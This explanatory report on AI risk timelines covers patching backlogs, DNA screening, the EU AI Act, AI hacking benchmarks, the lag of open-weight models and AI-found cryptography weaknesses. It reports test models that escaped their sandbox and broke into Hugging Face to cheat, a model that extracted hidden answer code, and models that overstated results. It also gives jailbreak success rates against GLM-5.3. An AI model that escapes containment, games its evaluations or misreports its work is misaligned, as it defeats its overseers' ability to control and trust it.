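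VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 repaired flaws, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026) repeated this count in the trade press, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. The dashboard had shown 421 patches in early September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers added about 208 in two months. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone,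 but it is right, on either count, that flaws are being found much faster than they are repaired.

The main constraint is the number of people available to check and handle reports. Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and judged 94 percent of them real, and Anthropic says it has confirmed many more than it has had the capacity to report. Sending reports without that check moves the work to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Severity ratings also add to maintainers' work. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated in September, Claude called 91.5 percent serious, while maintainers called 51.3 percent serious.

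Organizations that fix their own code have been much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to their fixing their own software, without having to go through volunteers or a disclosure process.

Installing fixes takes further time. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises data from about 13,000 organisations on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The organisations had fully repaired 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43. The median presumably leaves out flaws that remained open. These data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, so the decline in repairs has other causes.

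When a patch comes out early, the finder usually waits about 45 days before publishing details. That is only slightly longer than the 43-day median, so even among organisations that do repair their systems, nearly half may still be exposed when the details appear. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that organisations have reasons to delay. Administrators must test each patch for conflicts while keeping their services running, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

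### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to any sequence they specify. Screening means that the company making the DNA compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Screening is relevant to AI because a model might one day guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the novice would still have to get the DNA.

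A public warning came in June 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by mail order. A little over three years later, in November 2009, five large suppliers that had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium agreed on a common screening protocol. The US government issued voluntary guidance in October 2010. The consortium has since grown and estimates that its members represent about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

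The remaining suppliers weaken the protection for everyone, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Members can also miss dangerous orders, since a buyer can disguise an order or split it among several companies. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

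In April 2024 the White House issued a framework meant to get more DNA suppliers to screen orders. Starting on 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that did so. On 5 May 2025 an executive order from a new president called for the framework to be revised or replaced within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new text. No rule binds all suppliers worldwide, so screening is still not fully in place 20 years after the smallpox order. Buyers can now also make DNA with machines in their own laboratories, so the makers of those machines must act too.

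Screening orders for dangerous sequences has also become harder. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers improved it before publication, but the new versions still missed about 3 percent of the variants most likely to work as toxins. Matching an order against a list of known sequences is a solved problem, but recognising a dangerous function in a sequence unlike any on the list is still partly a research problem, so suppliers that installed screening years ago have to keep upgrading it.

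### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a broad law can take even when its supporters have the votes. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements start in stages:

- 2 February 2025: bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, 3.8 years after the proposal.
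- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, after 4.3 years.
- 2 August 2026: under the original timetable, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, after 5.3 years.
- 2 August 2027: under the original timetable, duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, after 6.3 years.

The second of these dates makes legislators' reaction to chatbots look slower than it was. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and Parliament adopted its version of such rules in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The duties took effect a little over two years later. Legislators saved time by adding the rules to a bill that was already under negotiation. But the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and gave developers until August 2027 to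 bring models already on the market into compliance.

The high-risk duties ran into the same problem as cryptography, where suppliers waited for a standard before building anything. The Act states broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest, and those for regulated products to August 2028. On those dates, the duties would apply 6.6 and 7.3 years after the Act was proposed.

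These intervals combine two different values of *y*. The legislature's time starts with the proposal. A company that waits for the final text before preparing has only the time between adoption and application, which was about nine months for the bans and would be three and a half years for high-risk uses under the postponement. A duty can also apply in law for some time before most companies meet it. Similarly, federal agencies missed NIST's deadlines for SHA-1.

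### More parties, longer times

Comparing different measures is an uncertain way to judge how the number of parties who must agree affects *y*, because a law and a software patch differ in many other ways. Comparing versions of the same measure is safer. Five DNA suppliers agreed on screening in about three years, but the industry as a whole has not done so in 20. Businesses fixed thousands of flaws in their own code in weeks, while many reports to volunteer maintainers went unanswered for months. In both cases, *y* was longer when the work depended on more parties with separate budgets and priorities.

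SL5 is a partial exception. One company could decide to adopt it, but would depend on chip makers and builders, and would have to wait for construction even if they all cooperated. How long a measure takes also depends on whether anyone knows how to do the work, not only on how many parties are involved. Even the longest times in the table could be too short for SL5 and for screening AI-designed DNA, because both need research results that nobody can schedule.

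The table gives times in years unless otherwise noted. Planned times come from official timetables or stated goals, and no one has yet achieved them.

| Measure | Who must act | Achieved | Planned or unfinished | Known solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons safeguards at Anthropic | One company | 1.7 | | Yes, though people still find ways around it |
| Weapons safeguards at OpenAI | One company | 1.6 | | Yes, with the same weakness |
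| DNA screening by the first consortium members | Five companies | 3.4 | | For known sequences |
| SL5 security | A developer, chip makers, builders, perhaps a government | | About 2 to 4, from March 2026 | Only in part |
| Repair of open-source flaws | Finders, maintainers and every user | 12% of reports patched by November 2026 | 90 days until details become public | Usually |
| EU bans on certain practices | EU institutions, 27 states, companies | 3.8 | | Yes |
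| EU duties for general-purpose models | The same | 4.3, without fines at first | | In part, as methods for testing models are immature |
| EU duties for high-risk uses and products | The same, plus standards bodies | | 5.3 to 6.3 at first, 6.6 to 7.3 as postponed | In part, as standards came late |
| DNA screening by all suppliers | Suppliers, equipment makers and governments worldwide | | 20 so far | Not for all AI-designed sequences |

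## How soon do dangerous AI capabilities arrive?

Anthropic's 20 months of work on weapons safeguards was fast enough only if no model could help build such weapons before the safeguards were ready. That depends on *z* in Mosca's inequality, the time until a given capability first appears in a leading model. Leading models already have several hacking abilities, so *z* is zero for those. Nobody has shown that a model has certain other capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a virus in a laboratory, and estimates of when one will are based on trends that recent progress has outpaced.

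### Defining and testing a threshold

Estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive requires defining them first. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American policy institute CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor who wants to cause a particular harm. For example, a novice who wants to release a virus lacks knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. A well-equipped state laboratory may lack only some of the knowledge. A model that supplies that knowledge could therefore enable the laboratory to succeed, while the novice would still lack materials and skill.

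AI companies write thresholds that are easier to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

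Nobody can safely test that on real power stations, so testers use substitutes. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a small isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In exploit benchmarks, it gets a known flaw and must write a working attack that uses it. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must take over step by step. AISI, the British institute, has one called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps and about 20 computers, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Experts then have to judge whether good results on such tests show that a model has the ability in the definition.

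### Mythos in April, Astra in September

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had. Neither network had defenders watching it or a penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

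The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. The best models' scores on this index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was two to three months ahead.

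The index mostly measures skill at building exploits. Epoch AI considered the size of the advance in finding flaws unclear. Companies in Project Glasswing reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search, and a security startup says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The ability to build exploits thus has a fairly clear arrival date of April 2026, while the ability to find flaws arrived earlier and more gradually.

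OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but it might have learned about the software flaws in that benchmark during training, so OpenAI tested it on 20 more recent ones. In this second test, Astra took full control far more often than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account complete control.

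The definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, while the expert tests OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's conclusion about other systems rests on its own judgment, although it had little to gain commercially from exaggerating, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and accepted that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates Astra's release to 3 September, two days after the announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions.

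Someone who started preparing at the High designation in February would have had about seven months before the Critical level arrived, compared with 25 days for someone who waited for the August statement.

Serious harm also came before the announcement. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment through an unknown flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. The date a company declares a threshold crossed is therefore a late estimate of *z*.

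### A doubling-time calculation

For abilities that haven't arrived, the usual method is to extend a trend. The best-known trend uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Testers give a model many tasks, record how long human experts take over each one, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a chosen success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait for it to grow from *h* to a target *H* is

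*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives figures for hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months for the leading models since late 2024. Reaching tasks that take an expert a full working day, or 480 minutes, requires a 30-fold increase, or 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months each, that would take 23 months from Sonnet 4.5's release, until August 2027. At the 8-month doubling time AISI had estimated three months earlier, it would take 39 months, until around the start of 2029.

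The actual wait was less than eight months. When AISI published its results in May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks rated at more than eight hours, on every attempt. The starting point explains only part of the error. AISI considers Sonnet 4.5 to have been behind the best hacking models of its time, but even a starting horizon four times as long would bring the predicted date forward by only two doubling times, to November 2026.

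Other estimates of the doubling time are similar. A study by the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024. METR revised its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's result that recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

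The time horizon must double 2.1 times to grow from a 40-hour week to a month of work (about 170 hours), which would take seven and a half months. Counting from Astra's release, it would reach a month in April 2027. The starting horizon is much less certain than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the April date by about four months, to December 2026 or August 2027.

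### What a time horizon leaves out

A horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long it takes a model. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks are tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. The people METR timed were also new to the project. Horizons vary by field as well. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours on software tasks at 50 percent reliability, while Lyptus found about three hours on hacking tasks, with a limited computing budget.

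AISI's hacking figures have errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. This limit understates what attackers could do, since they don't face it and performance on the cyber ranges was still improving at 100 million tokens. The lack of defenders in AISI's tasks has the opposite effect, because real networks have them.

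Tests also have too few tasks that very capable models fail. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks in November. Some models also cheat. In June METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as failures is a problem for estimates of when dangerous hacking will arrive, because breaking into the marking system is itself a hacking skill.

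AISI says its trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The bank in the example can use the trend to calculate when a model might be able to do eight-hour tasks, but it still has to decide whether such a model could get into its systems.

### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the longest 50 percent horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. METR's update implies a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, so the outcome was already close to the forecast's 80th percentile with several weeks of the year left. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result that high about one time in five. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between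 the forecast and the update.

Forecasts about biology were less accurate. For a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. Most of the experts didn't expect such a model before 2030. Tests for the same study suggested that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached that level.

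The experts' forecast for the test was off by at least five years, but that is weak evidence about whether they misjudged the danger. An event estimated to have a 1.5 percent chance of happening each year will usually not happen in a given year, whether the estimate is right or five times too high. Passing a written test is also very different from making a virus. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the laboratory work itself, and AI made no significant difference to how many completed the stages. That trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a modest effect, so it doesn't establish when the capability will arrive. It shows only that *z* had probably not run out for novices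 by then.

Skilled users are closer to dangerous capabilities than less skilled users are. Researchers recently used specially trained models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 of these genomes, and 16 worked.

A low benchmark score can also be a poor guide to how much time is left. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the same setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

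### Slower progress on judgment

These examples all point the same way, but people tend to write about forecasts that failed dramatically. Other results from the same autumn were much less impressive. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

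METR's November update included similar tasks, which asked models to design new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The article connects this result to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

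Success at hacking is easy to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't. AI's weak judgment in research should therefore do little to reassure a hospital worried about being hacked. That weakness is more relevant to the fear that AI will take over AI research, which would make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner.

METR spent time inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,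 and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the finding is right, a doubling time measured over the past two years is already too long. Models may be able to speed up research greatly by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to try.

### Forecasts of general intelligence

Company leaders more often forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define differently. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a hard test, he has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding standard, "minimal AGI", for a system that can do the kinds of thinking most people can do. In November, Legg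 gave a provisional 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028.

Both forecasts could be right, since Legg's system would come first. Neither gives a *z* for a particular safety measure. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level while both men still thought AGI was in the future, so a water company that planned around their dates would have prepared for hacking too late. The forecasts are more relevant to measures against losing control of a system that can do nearly everything people can.

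### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to estimate the adaptation buffer, *b*, is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability as the number of days between the release of each major open model and that of the first public closed model with the same score. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag at about 4.4 months.

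Open models probably lag further behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's mid-2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months came from one open model, GLM-5.2, which matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on the cyber ranges. For most of 2025, the estimate had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

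An average hides differences between abilities. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

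GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, closed much of that gap by September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could build complete exploits unaided, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the American testing centre CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months is counted from the model's release, GLM-5.3 would be slightly below Mythos Preview.

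Some attackers may not have to wait for an open model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. Other safeguards check what it doesn't refuse, but a persistent attacker can try many times.

The table gives the resulting dates. Its third row assumes that AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months also applies to Astra.

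| Capability | First closed model | First open-weight model | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a simulated network with no defenders | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Under 4 months |
| Building complete exploits unaided | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Attacking well-protected systems (OpenAI's Critical level) | Astra, September 2026 | Expected January to April 2027 | 4 to 7 months |
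| Guiding a novice through laboratory work on a virus | Not shown | Not shown | Unknown |

A hospital that began preparing for Astra's abilities when OpenAI announced them had four to seven months before anyone could download a similar model. Waiting until early December to begin shortens that to one to four months.

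## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in current cryptography?

In the first week of December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. The agencies did not say which methods were affected, so organizations, unlike the hospital preparing for Astra, did not know exactly what to prepare for. The government already had a plan, with dates, for replacing most public-key cryptography, but officials had designed it for the threat from quantum computers. Few planners had accounted for weaknesses found by AI when they estimated *z* in Mosca's inequality.

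### The plan before 2026

National Security Memorandum 10, a 2022 presidential directive, set 2035 as the target for federal agencies to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. When NIST issued the first standards in August 2024, agencies had a little over eleven years left. According to the NIST roadmap described in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026), earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years, and this one could too. Agencies could therefore meet the 2035 target only if this migration went about as fast as the quickest earlier ones.

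The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2024) that some experts expected a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years. That put *z* in the same range as *y*, so the slack for information with no shelf life was anywhere from −10 to 10 years. In the middle of both ranges the slack was zero, and any need to keep data secret for longer would have made it negative. An agency that applied the rule in late 2024 would have concluded that it should start immediately.

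### Earlier deadlines in 2026

At the end of March 2026, two papers lowered estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break elliptic-curve cryptography. This family of public-key methods relies on a different mathematical problem from RSA and gets similar security from much shorter keys. Websites, phones and cryptocurrencies commonly use 256-bit curves. Researchers at Google calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could recover a 256-bit key in minutes. Earlier estimates were about 20 times as high. A team from the California Institute of Technology and the start-up Oratomic calculated that about 10,000 qubits might be enough if each was a single atom that the machine could move, though the attack would take much longer.

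Nobody has built a machine of either kind that works well enough. The arrival date depends on both how large a machine the attack requires and how quickly engineers can build larger ones, so a better algorithm shortens *z* even if the hardware doesn't improve.

In March, Google moved its recommended deadline for finishing the post-quantum migration up to 2029, a year before the date most planners had been using (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which sets earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems. Those systems must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. Other federal systems still have until 2035.

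The order also calls for guidance within 270 days, around March 2027, on what to include in a cryptographic bill of materials, which lists the encryption methods inside a product. Agencies will need these lists to find what they have to replace, and the first deadline comes less than four years after the guidance is due.

On 6 October the GAO reported that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it looked for. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) lists the gaps: too few cryptography experts, incomplete inventories, no process for funding the migration, and no plans for testing the new methods. Some agencies may have done most of this work, but the finding shows that many were still preparing to replace their cryptography more than two years after the standards came out and four years after the 2035 target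 was set.

Three weeks later, on 27 October, NIST published the final version of its transition report, by Moody and colleagues. NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The five years in between are for lower-risk systems and older technology. Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the 2024 draft deprecated only the shorter keys after 2030, while the final report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size.

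By then post-quantum key exchange was common on popular websites, but the rest of the migration had hardly begun.

### The announcements of 2 to 5 December

On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of "some cryptography currently in use". In the NSA's published version, the agencies add that, after consulting the companies, they see no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

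The NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to speed up their migration immediately. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, said such NSA warnings are quite rare.

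Some of the urgency may have come from an existing deadline. The NSA's current rules for national security systems, known as CNSA 2.0, require most new equipment to support the post-quantum methods from 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so suppliers would probably have had a reminder in December anyway.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already called the discovery new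 and valid after a briefing from the NSA, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

The companies and agencies withheld almost all the technical details, including the algorithms, the key sizes and the amount of computing an attack would take. The companies are also keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

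In March, Google's researchers kept their quantum attack circuit secret but still published a cryptographic proof that they had a circuit of the stated size. The December statements included nothing similar, so outsiders know that the weaknesses exist but not how serious they are.

The result was a confusing week. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger while bitcoin plunged and the shares of security companies soared. People who had been briefed could not explain the situation because, as Soghoian (2026) understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, they had promised to keep the details secret and risked being excluded from later briefings if they spoke out.

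### Which methods are affected?

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. His main clue was a list of methods that the NSA wanted operators to look for in their systems. The list included another type of cryptography that mostly uses curves of about 256 bits, and every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. RSA was not on the list. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without much better quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned none.

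Ryan Hurst, a security engineer who says he trusts Valsorda's judgment, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The agency would therefore have listed the smaller curves for removal whether or not anyone had found a new attack. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) also note that the guidance does not call the listed methods broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems.

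Hurst's objection leaves the list with little value as evidence, but there is some other evidence. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a curve used across much of the internet, was broken. He added that cryptographers use this word more broadly than other people do. They call a method broken once an attack needs clearly less work than the designers intended, even if that is still more than anyone can do. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which was briefed, went further than Valsorda and told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). That was advice on what to assume, and Prince may have included RSA only as a precaution.

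A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore the best-supported guess, but it leaves open whether an attack would cost thousands of dollars or billions. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to migrate quickly.

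### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic published a different set of results, which many people then confused with the secret ones. The published results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum methods, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in such a grid. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys small but might also help an attacker.

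Unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on this mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of independent cryptographers, examined the attack and, according to Sabin, found that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences for today's security, but said they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

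Valsorda found the papers mildly reassuring, since AI companies were evidently searching for attacks on the new methods and this was the best they had found. That is reasonable based on the published work. But Mosca's rule treats an organisation as safe once it has migrated, and the new methods have their own threat arrival time. If the secret weaknesses had been in lattices and the published ones in elliptic curves, organisations that had migrated early would have had to start again. Browsers guard against this by running the new key exchange alongside an elliptic-curve one.

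### Threat arrival time

Mosca's definition of *z* covers any method of attack, but most official plans based their dates on quantum computers alone. A planner who followed every advance in quantum hardware during 2026 would have had no warning of the December discoveries, because AI models made them by working on mathematics.

Organisations that had started migrating early were right to do so, even though they had planned for a different attack. The new standards rely on different mathematics, so they work against the new threat as well as the old one. In other fields, a safeguard built for one threat may be useless against the next.

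The announcements don't give a new value for *z*. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe a barely practical attack that only a few organisations can afford for now. In that case *z* might be close to zero for a major intelligence agency but several years for a criminal gang. The attack could also be impractical for everyone until someone improves it.

Keeping the methods secret should delay attackers, but nobody can say for how long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that other well-equipped laboratories could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and argues that if it did, an earlier disclosure would have spared everyone a rushed migration. There is no public evidence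 that it knew, but the NSA employs many mathematicians, and leaks have revealed very little about what they have achieved in codebreaking.

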